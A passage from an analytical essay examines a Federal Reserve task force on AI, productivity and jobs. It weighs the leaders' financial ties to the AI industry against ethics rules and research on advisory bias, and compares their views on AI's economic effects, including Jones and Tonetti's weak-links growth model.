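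Higher rates might also do little to slow automation. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, built a model in which companies have to spend heavily on reorganizing before a new technology pays off. In the model, fighting inflation aggressively reduces the early boom in output and hours worked but barely slows adoption, even when the technology replaces labor. They also found that, from 2023 onward, large US banks' credit for investment grew about 6 percent more for companies in industries supplying the AI buildout than for other borrowers at the same bank, although the suppliers' loan rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. This is suggestive evidence at best, because those companies supply AI and the model is about companies that adopt it. But if the model is right, higher rates could reduce the extra hours workers would get from the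 boom without protecting them much from displacement.

### The objection that AI is outside the Fed's control

The Cato Institute argued after the November conference that the outcome the task force is studying lies almost entirely outside the Fed's control. Its commentary builds on Andreessen's argument that regulation holds back new technology in industries such as health care and housing. Congress, state legislatures and licensing boards make those rules, and the Fed can't change them through interest rates. Credible estimates of AI's effect on productivity also differ by a factor of about ten, so the institute thinks it unwise to base interest rates on a forecast. It would rather have the Fed follow a rule that ties the rate to observed inflation and unemployment, so that the rate would adjust if an AI boom appeared in the data.

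The Fed will set the wrong rate if it misreads a rise in unemployment, even one it could not have prevented. It does not control the price of oil, for example, but it still has to work out how an oil shock is affecting jobs and prices before it sets rates. Much of the institute's argument is still right. The Fed cannot decide how many clerks an insurance company employs, and Barr and Cook have both said that other policies would suit structural unemployment better. The institute is also right to distrust precise forecasts of productivity.

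Setting interest rates by a rule does not remove this difficulty, because most such rules need an estimate of the natural rate. The best known is the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. In a version that the Fed often uses, the recommended interest rate falls by one point for each point that unemployment is above its long-run level. With unemployment at 5.2 percent and a long-run level of 4.4 percent, the recommended rate falls by 0.8 points. If the long-run level has risen to 5.4 percent, the recommended rate rises by 0.2 points. The Fed would have to choose between these recommendations, which are one point apart, without being able to observe the long-run level.

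Other rules respond to the change in unemployment, so they do not require an estimate of its natural level. In this example, though, they would imply lower rates regardless of why unemployment rose, which is the wrong response if the cause is a mismatch of skills.

Warsh said at Jackson Hole that he wished economists understood the economy well enough to rely on something like the Taylor rule, but that they did not, at least not yet. In *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, Williams (2026) called understanding structural change as it happens, including changes in the natural rate of unemployment, one of the most fundamental challenges for policymakers.

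### What the mandate requires

The employment goal therefore requires the Fed to find out how AI is affecting employment. Barr called this "a crucial component" of the Fed's work in the years ahead. To tell weak demand from mismatch, the FOMC needs to know which workers AI displaces, whether they keep looking for work, and whether they could do the jobs employers are trying to fill. A task force that reported only on productivity would leave the committee without much of this information.

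But the Fed's duty to pursue maximum employment does not determine who should sit on the task force. Congress also gave the Fed a goal for prices, and rising prices hurt almost everyone. Yet three economists lead the Fed's task force on inflation, and few people would argue that the price goal entitles shoppers to a seat beside them. The senators could fairly reply that the leaders of the AI task force may gain from AI, while those economists do not stand to gain from inflation. But that reply relies on the claim about financial ties, not on the mandate.

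The mandate alone also doesn't establish the senators' argument about accuracy, which holds only if workers know something important that labor economists have missed and their data don't show.

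## Financial ties and the independence of advice

The mandate claim does not settle who should study AI's effect on jobs, so much of the senators' case depends on their objection to the people Warsh chose. In the letter published by the Office of Senator Warnock, they describe the three leaders' ties to the AI industry as "direct" and "potential conflicts". All three do have ties, but it is harder to say whether those ties make their advice less reliable.

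### Ties, conflicts and bias

A person has a financial tie to an industry when their income or wealth depends on it through pay, shares, investments or employment. They have a conflict of interest if they also have a duty to exercise judgment on behalf of others, in this case the FOMC and the public. They are biased if the tie actually changes their judgment.

A surgeon who owns shares in a company that makes knee implants has a financial tie to that company. She has a conflict of interest once she must decide whether a patient needs one of its implants, but she may still decide correctly every time. To show that she was biased, someone would have to compare her decisions with those of similar surgeons who own no shares, or with her own decisions before she bought them.

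Conflict-of-interest rules usually apply without proof of bias, because bias is hard to observe in a single case. In October 2021, after a trading scandal in which two Reserve Bank presidents left, the Fed banned its senior officials from buying individual stocks and bonds. It did so without waiting for evidence that the trading had affected a vote on interest rates. Lanman (2021) reported in *Federal Reserve bans officials from buying stocks and bonds* that one purpose of the ban was to guard against "even the appearance" of a conflict.

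The senators can therefore object to the leaders' ties without proving that anyone is biased. But their argument that a task force with such ties cannot produce real disagreement is a claim about bias, so it needs evidence.

The ties could also bias advice in either direction. AI companies sell more if employers believe that AI tools can do the work of many employees, and they face less pressure for regulation if voters believe that few people will lose their jobs. An AI executive might therefore have reason to exaggerate job losses to customers and play them down to the government.

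The incentive is clearer on productivity, since almost everyone who invests in AI gains when others expect large improvements. At Warsh's confirmation hearing in April, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, worried that much of the talk about AI and productivity was "hype by people who want to sell stock", according to Semafor's *Senators question Warsh's case for rate cuts* (2026). The task force did not yet exist, but his remark shows that the worry is not confined to Democrats.

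### The three leaders' ties

AP's *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (2026) describes Andreessen as a major investor in cryptocurrency firms and AI. His firm has invested in OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral. Partners in venture capital firms typically keep about 20 percent of the profits they make for outside investors, so a $100 million gain on a fund's stake in an AI company would bring its partners about $20 million.

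The senators do not mention that Andreessen also stands to gain from low interest rates. Investors value young companies mainly for profits they may make many years from now, and lower rates make those profits worth more today. If investors require a return of 8 percent a year, a payment of $1 billion in ten years is worth about $463 million now. At 7 percent, it is worth about $508 million, or 10 percent more. The Fed's rate affects these required returns only loosely, and other shareholders also stand to gain from lower rates. Still, a task force finding that AI would soon hold down inflation would make AI companies look more promising and strengthen the case for rate cuts.

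Andreessen's firm also spends money on politics. In August 2025, it was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI. At the task force's conference in November 2026, Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's economic impact (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*).

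Andreessen's advice to the Fed matched the cause his firm pays to promote. He may be sincere, since people spend money on causes they believe in, and many economists with no stake in AI think regulation slows the spread of new technology. But FOMC members have more reason to check the argument when it comes from him than when it comes from someone with nothing to gain.

Sharma's financial tie is through her employer, Microsoft, which sells AI tools and rents computing power to AI developers. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and the following month it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, where Jones now works. Sharma worked on Microsoft's AI products before she took over Xbox in early 2026. Microsoft pays its senior executives largely in shares, so she probably still gains when investors become more optimistic about AI.

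Smith raised the Xbox layoffs at the July hearing, but the six senators left them out of their letter. The layoffs aren't a financial tie, and FedScoop's account of the exchange does not attribute them to AI. They are relevant to Sharma's qualifications because she knows from experience how a large company decides whose jobs to cut, which economists usually have to infer from data. But an executive who has recently defended layoffs may not want a Fed report to dwell on what happened to the people laid off.

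Jones's tie is more recent and may be temporary. He took leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, which Saphir and Schneider describe as the company's internal think tank. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, three days after the task force's conference. If the company gave Jones shares or options, he was advising the Fed while investors' opinion of AI could have greatly affected his wealth. His tie is much weaker if he receives only a salary, and he has a professorship to return to.

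The size of the leaders' personal stakes is not known. The group's web page, the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), lists their names, job titles and employers, but not their shareholdings or any subjects they have agreed to stay out of. The senators' phrase "direct financial ties" therefore covers both a venture capitalist who may make a fortune from AI and an economist who may only draw a salary for a year or two.

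### The law on advisory panels

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly out of concern that industries were using advisory panels to influence agencies in private. Agencies covered by the act must publish a charter for each panel, announce its meetings, keep minutes and generally let the public attend. They must also ensure that the panel's membership is "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and that neither "the appointing authority" nor "any special interest" inappropriately influences its advice.

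Those last two conditions closely match critics' concerns about Warsh's task force, which are his role in choosing its leaders and the AI industry's influence on them. The Fed and the Central Intelligence Agency are exempt from the act, but the Fed could still follow the rules voluntarily.

Even if the act had covered the Fed, workers might not have won a seat. In 1983, a federal appeals court rejected an anti-hunger coalition's claim that President Reagan's cost-cutting commission, made up largely of business executives, was unbalanced. The court accepted that the commission's purpose was to apply private-sector management expertise to the government. Warsh could have argued similarly that he wanted expertise in technology, but his argument would have been weaker than Reagan's because he named his panel "Productivity and Jobs".

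Federal ethics rules distinguish between two kinds of outside adviser. Experts who give their own judgment usually count as special government employees and must avoid conflicts of interest or obtain a waiver. They also file financial disclosures, although these can be kept confidential, as Axios' *Elizabeth Warren asks Trump's crypto czar for public disclosures* (2025) notes in the case of David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Representatives, such as trade association or union officials, speak openly for a group. The conflict rules do not apply to them because everyone expects them to take their group's side.

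The senators would have had a better argument if they had distinguished between experts and representatives. Warsh defends the three leaders as experts, but the task force's page does not mention the disclosures or waivers that usually go with that role. If the leaders instead represent the technology industry, the usual safeguard is to include representatives of other interests. Warsh has not publicly committed to either safeguard.

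### The Fed's rules for its own officials

The investment policy that the FOMC (2022) adopted after the trading scandal bars the Fed's governors, the Reserve Bank presidents and the staff who regularly advise them from buying shares in individual companies or in funds that concentrate on one industry. They must give 45 days' notice before most trades and hold most investments for at least a year. The governors and presidents must also disclose their finances every year and report securities trades publicly within 45 days, according to the Federal Reserve's ethics page.

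Warsh had more to sell than most. He and Sean Croston, the Board's chief ethics official, set out the terms of his ethics agreement in letters they wrote before his confirmation (Croston and Warsh, 2026). Warsh agreed to sell his stake in Hebbia, which makes AI software for financial firms, and a long list of investment funds. One of his holdings, worth at most $500,000, included a stake in 11x, an "autonomous AI workforce platform", according to The News International's *Fed chair nominee Kevin Warsh discloses wealth, assets ahead of confirmation hearing*.

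Warsh also agreed to sell a fund that tracks 60 large Canadian companies, because ethics officials had concluded that his duties would involve matters affecting some of them. He told the Senate that he would sell virtually all of his financial assets "so that there's no question about my independence", according to CNA's *Fed nominee Warsh spars with Democratic senators over asset divestment plan*.

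Warsh still faced questions about his finances after selling the assets. He had valued his interests in one of the funds, Juggernaut, at a combined $100 million or more, according to Kitco's *Incoming Fed chair Warsh details first round of asset divestments* (2026). The committee's Democrats complain in the Senate Banking Committee's *In Exchange with Warren, Warsh Refuses to Disclose Who Paid Him* (2026) that at the July hearing he would not tell Elizabeth Warren who had paid him more than $100 million in connection with the sales. In November he had to report his wife's transactions involving a firm that invests in pet care, according to Derby's *Fed chair discloses wife's transactions in pet-care investments* (2026). The public knows less about the AI shares of the people advising him on AI than about his family's investments in pet care.

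| | Senior Fed officials | The three task force leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Buying shares in individual companies | Generally banned | No restriction announced |
| Public disclosure | Annual reports, plus reports of trades within 45 days | Employers listed, but not holdings |
| Confidential FOMC information | Access, with limits on trading | Generally none, unless the chair makes an exception |
| Role in interest rate decisions | Take part in them or advise on them regularly | Advise on longer-term questions |

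Fed officials and the task force's leaders have different roles, which justifies some of the difference in the rules. An official who knows about a rate decision in advance could make money from it within hours, while the task force is working on questions that may matter for years. The Fed also could not apply its full investment policy to Andreessen without stopping him from doing his job, which is to buy shares in individual companies. But it could publish the leaders' main AI holdings, or have them step aside when the group discusses their own companies, without losing their expertise.

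The criminal law on conflicts of interest might not help much here. It bars officials from working on a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. Officials must also treat the interests of their employer or business partners as their own, as described in Warsh's ethics agreement. Sharma would therefore share Microsoft's interests, Andreessen his firm's, and Jones Anthropic's if he is its employee. But under government regulations, broad policy that affects a large and diverse group of people is not a particular matter. A report about AI and the whole economy would probably count as broad policy, so the law might not bar the three leaders from working on it even if the Fed had made them special government employees.

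Confidential information is another potential problem. The FOMC (2025) reaffirmed security rules that protect the staff's economic forecasts and officials' private views on interest rates. People outside the Fed are generally not allowed to see this material, although the chair can authorize its release in writing. There is no evidence that the three leaders have seen any of it.

Warsh wants the task force's leaders to know what the Fed's own analysts think. The staff can tell them a great deal from published research, but may sometimes find it hard to separate that from what they have learned while preparing confidential forecasts. A hint about where interest rates are going would be of little use to a professor, but an active investor could profit from it, so the Fed has good reason to explain how it is keeping such information from the task force.

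The Fed's rules also address the benefit a company can gain from appearing to have exclusive contact with the Fed. Under a separate FOMC policy, staff should avoid giving any firm a "prestige advantage" over its competitors. The three leaders work for Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic and Microsoft, while Google, Meta and Amazon have nobody in the group. The policy covers the staff's dealings with the public, not the chair's appointments, but it's hard to see why the concern would disappear when a company's employee helps lead a Fed review.

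### Does a financial tie change advice?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from medicine, where outside advisers vote on specific drugs and disclose which companies pay them. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of the US Food and Drug Administration's drug advisory committees between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with ties to the company whose product was under review, to its competitors, to both or to neither.

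Members with ties only to the company had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50 percent chance of voting for the company, a member with ties only to the company would have a 60 percent chance. Members who served on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds of members with no ties, which would raise the 50 percent chance to 83 percent. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties.

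This result is not reassuring about Andreessen, even though his firm has stakes in many AI companies. A drug adviser who is paid by several competing companies may lose from one what she gains from another, so her interests partly cancel out. But the task force is not choosing between competitors such as OpenAI and Mistral. If the FOMC and investors become more optimistic about AI in general, most of Andreessen's AI investments are likely to benefit together, so owning many of them gives him no reason to be neutral.

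Pham-Kanter's results for members tied to a single company are more relevant to Sharma and Jones, but they do not show that the money changed anyone's mind. Drug companies may hire experts who already like their products, just as Anthropic may appeal to economists who already expect AI to be important. The FDA's advisers also answered narrow questions about a product, while the task force leaders can decide which parts of a broad subject to study. That gives them more room for judgment, so bias could have a larger effect and would be harder to detect.

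The number of people on a panel also matters. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. It found that excluding members with conflicts would have produced less favorable margins for the drug in most of the votes studied, but would not have changed which side had the majority. Those committees usually had many members without conflicts. Every leader of the Fed's task force has a tie to the AI industry, so there is no leader without one to outvote or correct the others.

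People can also have an interest in a finding without owning shares. *Fifty Shades of QE*, by Brian Fabo, Martina Jančoková and colleagues (2021), compared 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which central banks buy large amounts of bonds to lower long-term interest rates. All of the studies by central bank researchers found a statistically significant effect on economic output, but only half of those by academics did. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects also tended to have more successful careers afterwards.

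Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek later challenged the finding, showing that some of the differences were no longer statistically significant when they gave less weight to extreme estimates. Fabo and his coauthors replied that those estimates came from influential papers and that there was no good reason to discount them. A gap between the two groups also does not show which one is right. Central bank economists may know more about how bond purchases work, and academics may have their own reasons to publish surprising or critical results.

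This study is more relevant to Jones than to the other two leaders, because he is an economist whose current employer has a stake in the subject he is studying. He could feel some pressure even if he owned no Anthropic shares, especially if he wanted to stay at the company. But the study is also awkward for the senators, because it concerns people with no ties to private industry. If a central bank's employees can be too generous in judging its policies, then the Fed's staff, who are supposed to help keep the task force honest, may have loyalties of their own.

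None of this establishes that Andreessen, Sharma or Jones is biased. The FDA research gives the FOMC reason to be more skeptical of their advice than of advice from equally knowledgeable people without financial ties. It does not show how far the committee should adjust the advisers' estimates or, for jobs, even whether to adjust them up or down.

### Expertise, disclosure and the interests of unions

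Warsh's supporters can argue, with some truth, that many of the people who know most about AI work for AI companies or invest in them. The companies can see how customers use their tools, which outsiders usually cannot. But this is a better reason to include someone from the industry than to choose three people with ties to it. Many university economists study automation without working for an AI company, and Warsh had no trouble finding professors for his other task forces.

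The industry could also have shared what it knows without leading the review. Andreessen and Sharma could have testified, as Warsh expects people affected by AI to do, and the Fed could have asked Anthropic for data without putting one of its researchers in charge. If testimony is enough to convey what workers know, Warsh needs to explain why it isn't enough for technology executives. He might argue that the technology is changing too fast for occasional testimony, but its effects on work may also be changing too fast.

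Another reply is that the ties are public, so everyone on the FOMC knows where the three leaders work and can be skeptical of their advice. But Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can backfire. They asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who could see it better. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the higher suggestions.

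The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or they may have expected people to discount what they said. FOMC members are far more experienced than the volunteers in that experiment, and have staff to check the numbers they hear. They would also find it easier to be skeptical if they knew how much each leader stood to gain, which they can't learn from the names of the leaders' employers.

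The hardest objection for the senators to answer is that union officials have interests too. They answer to their members, so they may oppose automation even when it would lower prices for everyone and create jobs elsewhere. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and what is good for union members may not be good for younger people looking for their first job. Replacing the three leaders with three union officials would create a different imbalance.

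But the senators asked only to add worker representation, and a union official's interests would differ from those of the current leaders. Both may be biased, but an AI investor has a reason to notice when a forecast of job losses is too high, and a union official has a reason to notice when it is too low. The FOMC would still need people with no stake in the outcome to judge between them, perhaps the Fed's staff or a labor economist.

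Removing every financial tie would not make the panel independent of Warsh. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, asked Warsh in June what the task forces were for. Waller said that if he knew who was on them, he could tell Warsh what they would say, according to Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wanted a 'Good Family Fight' at the Fed*. He was talking about all five groups, including those led mainly by academics. A chair who wants a particular conclusion can usually find qualified people who already believe it and have no financial stake in the companies concerned.

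### What "no financial ties" would exclude

The senators asked for new members with "no financial ties" to the AI industry but did not define the phrase. Taken literally, it would exclude many of the workers they want the Fed to hear from.

A worker can have a financial tie to AI through her retirement savings and still depend far more on her job. A warehouse worker might earn $45,000 a year and have $60,000 in a retirement account invested in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In 2025, seven big technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of that index, so she would have about $20,000 in their shares. If the shares rose by 30 percent, she would gain $6,000 on paper. If AI put her out of work for six months, she would lose $22,500 in wages before any unemployment benefits.

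A traditional pension creates an even weaker tie. The plan may own AI shares, but it promises her a fixed monthly payment, and her employer normally has to make up the difference if the investments do badly. The FOMC's investment policy exempts assets held in such plans and lets officials buy diversified funds and keep some shares they already own. Warsh, for example, kept his shares in the delivery company United Parcel Service and promised to stay out of matters that would directly affect it. A literal ban on financial ties would therefore be stricter for a warehouse worker who gives advice than for the officials who set interest rates.

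People who work in the technology industry are a more difficult case. A video game tester at one of Microsoft's studios may have seen firsthand how AI changes creative work, but Microsoft pays her salary, as it pays Sharma's. An electrician who builds data centers earns his living from the AI boom. Unions can also have financial ties. In 2025, the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million AI training program for teachers with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone from that union could still speak for teachers, but a strict reading of the senators' request would exclude them.

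A workable rule would be based on whether a person stands to gain or lose a substantial amount from AI companies' success. It could allow members to hold pensions and diversified funds but exclude AI company executives, venture capitalists who invest in AI companies, and people with large individual shareholdings. Ordinary employees of technology companies could serve if they disclosed where they worked, since a tester with a modest salary and no shares is in a very different position from an executive. Unions would have to disclose any money they receive from AI companies.

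Under this rule, the warehouse worker and the electrician would qualify. The rule would exclude Andreessen, and it would also exclude Sharma because of the Microsoft executive role. Jones might qualify if he receives only a salary, but not if he has a large holding of Anthropic shares, so the Fed would need to know what he owns before applying the rule to him.

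## How far the three leaders disagree about AI

The senators claim that leaders who all have ties to the AI industry cannot give Warsh the disagreement he says he wants. At least two of the leaders, Andreessen and Jones, have said enough about AI to test this claim.

People who agree that AI will be important can still disagree about how large its economic effects will be, how soon they will come, who will gain and what governments should do. For example, two forecasters might both expect rapid growth, but one might expect wages to rise with it while the other expects most of the gains to go to shareholders. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

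Warsh told the November conference that the big questions were "magnitude, scope, and timing", according to Reuters' *US Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'*. He did not list who gains as one of them, although the staff scenarios he described in the same speech differ partly on that point.

### Andreessen on jobs and regulation

Andreessen has two arguments for why AI will not cause mass unemployment, and they fit together badly.

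Andreessen mainly argues that AI makes each worker more productive, so companies will want more workers. In spring 2026 he wrote that "'AI job loss' narratives are all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom", according to Common Dreams. He thinks companies were overstaffed anyway and are using AI as a "silver bullet excuse" for layoffs (Angelo, 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*). In *Marc Andreessen*, an interview for Lenny's Newsletter, he argued that AI is arriving just in time to make up for shrinking populations and weak productivity growth.

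Andreessen's firm, a16z, has published a longer version of the case, *The AI Job Apocalypse Is a Complete Fantasy*, written by one of his colleagues. The essay points out that farming employed about a third of American workers in the early 20th century and about 2 percent by 2017, while farm output almost tripled and the workers found jobs in other industries. It also uses the example of spreadsheets, counting about 1 million bookkeeping jobs lost and about 1.5 million financial analyst jobs gained, according to Fortune (2026).

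This history is good evidence against permanent mass unemployment, which people have wrongly predicted many times, but much weaker evidence about what happened to the people whose jobs disappeared. A net gain of half a million jobs is possible even if very few bookkeepers became analysts. Farming also shrank over several generations, so much of the change came from farmers' children choosing other work, and AI may not allow that much time.

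Andreessen also argues that the law protects many jobs. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in March 2024 that AI would not destroy all the jobs "because it's illegal to do that", since so many occupations require licenses, according to the transcript in Brothers Judd Blog's *THE SABOTS WILL BE 3-D PRINTED* (2024). But he worried that doctors' licensing rules and teachers' unions would keep AI out of health care and education.

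He returned to this idea at the November 2026 conference, where he divided the economy into fast and slow sectors. In consumer electronics and media, companies adopt new technology quickly and prices fall. In health care, education and housing, governments restrict supply or subsidize demand, so prices stay high even when the technology improves. The Cato Institute quotes his conclusion that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by AI's economic impact.

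Andreessen wants governments to remove the rules that he says protect these jobs. If a state let AI do most of what a licensed nurse or teacher does, he could no longer use his legal argument to reassure people in those occupations, and would have to rely entirely on the argument that higher productivity creates jobs.

That argument depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. In October 2025, Andreessen predicted that with enough productivity growth "the price of business services will collapse", according to Fortune (2025). If the price of preparing a company's accounts fell by 90 percent, an accountant would need ten times as many clients to earn the same revenue. AI might let her serve that many, but all the accountants could keep their jobs and incomes only if customers bought about ten times as much accounting. Demand might grow that much for software or legal advice, which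 many people now go without, but this seems unlikely for tax returns.

### Jones's weak links model

Jones also thinks that bottlenecks will limit AI's effect on growth, but the bottlenecks he describes are tasks that machines can't yet do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation to do.

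Jones calls such tasks weak links, after the saying about chains. He and Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford, turned the idea into a mathematical model of the US economy. Their 2026 paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treats all production as a collection of tasks that either people or machines can perform.

The result depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is zero, the tasks can't replace each other at all, just as an extra wheel can't make up for a car's missing engine. If σ is 1 or more, no single task is essential. Jones and Tonetti assume σ is 0.3, which makes tasks poor substitutes.

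They then ask what would happen if AI could do some of the tasks in unlimited quantities while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of all costs, then

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

An insurance office might have two equally expensive teams, one that checks documents and one that talks to customers. If AI takes over the checking and can do as much of it as anyone wants, *s* is one-half and the expression in the first bracket equals 2.

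If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the office handles twice as many claims. Unlimited checking helps the other team somewhat, perhaps because thorough checks leave fewer questions to ask customers. But somebody still has to talk to the customers. If σ is 0.3, the exponent is about 0.43 and output rises by only 35 percent.

| Tasks that AI can do without limit | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
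|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (one-third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all tasks, by cost | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of all tasks, by cost | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Unlimited software would therefore make the country only 1 or 2 percent richer at the lower values of σ. Jones estimates a 19 percent gain from automating all cognitive labor, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

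The calculation leaves out the people who used to check documents. If all of them could join the customer team and do equally well there, the office's output would double again. If none could, the office would get only the gain in the table and the former checkers would be out of work. Even the effect on growth therefore depends partly on what displaced workers can do next.

Some evidence supports the low value of σ. Most studies find that companies can't easily replace labor with capital (machines, buildings and software), and Jones and Tonetti cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. They also note that computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would probably have spent a larger share of their money on it. But these estimates are based on machines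 that could do only a limited range of tasks, and AI may be a better substitute for people.

Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures, which they regard as extremes. In the slow one, automation continues as it has across US business since 1950. Annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be without the acceleration. In the fast one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In a May talk to Stanford alumni, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones showed a newer version of the fast simulation in which growth reaches 13 percent.

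Financial Express described the three leaders as AI optimists who largely agree, and quoted Jones as writing that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links. But many people who follow AI closely think he is too cautious. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts the large effects that AI researchers and chief executives expect with an earlier Jones and Tonetti estimate that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. By contrast, the economist Arnold Kling (2026), in *AI links*, called Jones's essay "a fairly standard economist's take".

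### What Jones says about workers

In the weak links model, whoever does the scarce work earns the most. Jones's favorite example is radiology. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do much more than read scans, and faster scan reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones told the alumni that automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise wages. But he expects wages to fall when AI can do every task in a job, and gives Uber drivers as an example.

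A person's prospects then depend on whether the automation of their job stops at 75 percent or continues to 100. The model can't predict which will happen to a particular driver or clerk, but it suggests that someone's pay could rise for years and then fall quickly once AI can do the last few tasks.

For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti describe three possible outcomes. If machines eventually do every task, the owners of capital receive all the income. If people always have to do some essential tasks, almost all the income eventually goes to workers, because the machines' output becomes so plentiful that it is worth very little. In the third, intermediate case, capital owners and workers split income roughly as they do now. In the slow simulation, growth looks the same in all three cases for about 75 years, so the Fed could not tell from growth figures alone which outcome to expect.

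In the data that Jones and Tonetti use, labor's share of private business income fell from 67 percent in 2000 to 58 percent in 2023. In a lecture reposted by survival8 (2026), Jones said economists still debate whether automation or companies' market power caused the decline.

Jones has also considered what to do if work no longer provides most people with an income. In February slides, he wrote that labor's role as the main thing people sell to support themselves was "likely to change". By May he had rephrased this as a question, "Could change in the future?", though the difference may only have been one of tone. Both times, he said that a country with far more income would have far more to redistribute, and asked whether rich countries might need to redistribute more than they do now. He wrote only "Transition hard?" about the period before then.

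### Has Jones studied displaced workers?

Warsh defended Jones to the Senate as an expert on what technology shocks do to workers, which is partly true. Jones and Tonetti estimate how many tasks machines took over in several industries, in some cases going back to 1950. They conclude that without further automation after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional labor and capital don't explain.

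The estimate is fragile because the two economists relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks companies had automated and when. They label the paper preliminary. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February presentation, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

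More importantly for Warsh's claim, the paper does not track people who lost their jobs. Its model assumes that workers move to the remaining tasks immediately and at no cost, so nobody is unemployed. In the model, automation even makes labor more productive, because the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks. This simplification is reasonable for studying 70 years of growth, but it leaves out the months without work and the lower pay afterwards that worry the senators.

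Jones's other publications don't fill this gap. The five works on AI listed at the end of his May slides concern economic growth and catastrophic risk. His best-known earlier research is about where new ideas come from and why they are getting harder to find. He also coauthored an influential 2019 study of the labor market, but it is about discrimination, not machines. It found that 20 to 40 percent of the growth in US output per person between 1960 and 2010 came from better use of talent, as women and Black Americans entered occupations that had largely excluded them. It would have been more accurate for Warsh to call Jones an expert on growth who has studied automation.

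### Sharma on agents and organizations

Sharma has said much less in public than the other two about AI's effect on the economy, and has published no research on it. Her fullest statement is an interview from August 2025, when she oversaw AI products at Microsoft. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *How 80,000 companies build with AI*, she predicted that companies would have more AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) than employees. She also predicted that "work charts" organized around tasks would replace charts of who reports to whom. According to the summary in Lenny's Wisdom's *How 80,000 companies build with AI* (2025), her view is that agents eliminate layers of an organization.

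This is not a forecast of job losses, because a company could add thousands of agents and keep all its staff. But eliminating layers usually means fewer managers, and Sharma also expected generalists to do well, which might be bad for specialists. The summaries don't cover what the people in those layers would do instead.

Sharma's July 2026 announcement of the Xbox layoffs does not clarify her view. She told employees that she would reduce the team by about 3,200, including about 1,600 jobs that day, and that four studios would leave the company. Hindustan Times' *Xbox CEO Asha Sharma joins federal task force on 'productivity and jobs'* quotes a passage from the announcement that does not mention AI. She has not widely publicized any view on whether AI will raise or lower wages.

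### Where the three differ

| | Andreessen | Jones | Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | Large, but smaller than utopians or doomers expect | Eventually very large; growth could exceed 5% a year | No estimate |
| Speed | Quick in lightly regulated industries, slow elsewhere | Probably gradual, over decades | Expected agents to outnumber employees by 2026 |
| Jobs and wages | A jobs boom | Higher wages where some tasks still need people, lower where none do | Fewer layers in companies; no view on wages |
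| Who gains | Workers and consumers | Depends on what stays scarce; may require redistribution | No stated view |
| Public policy | Less regulation | More spending on AI safety, and perhaps a tax on AI chips | No stated view |

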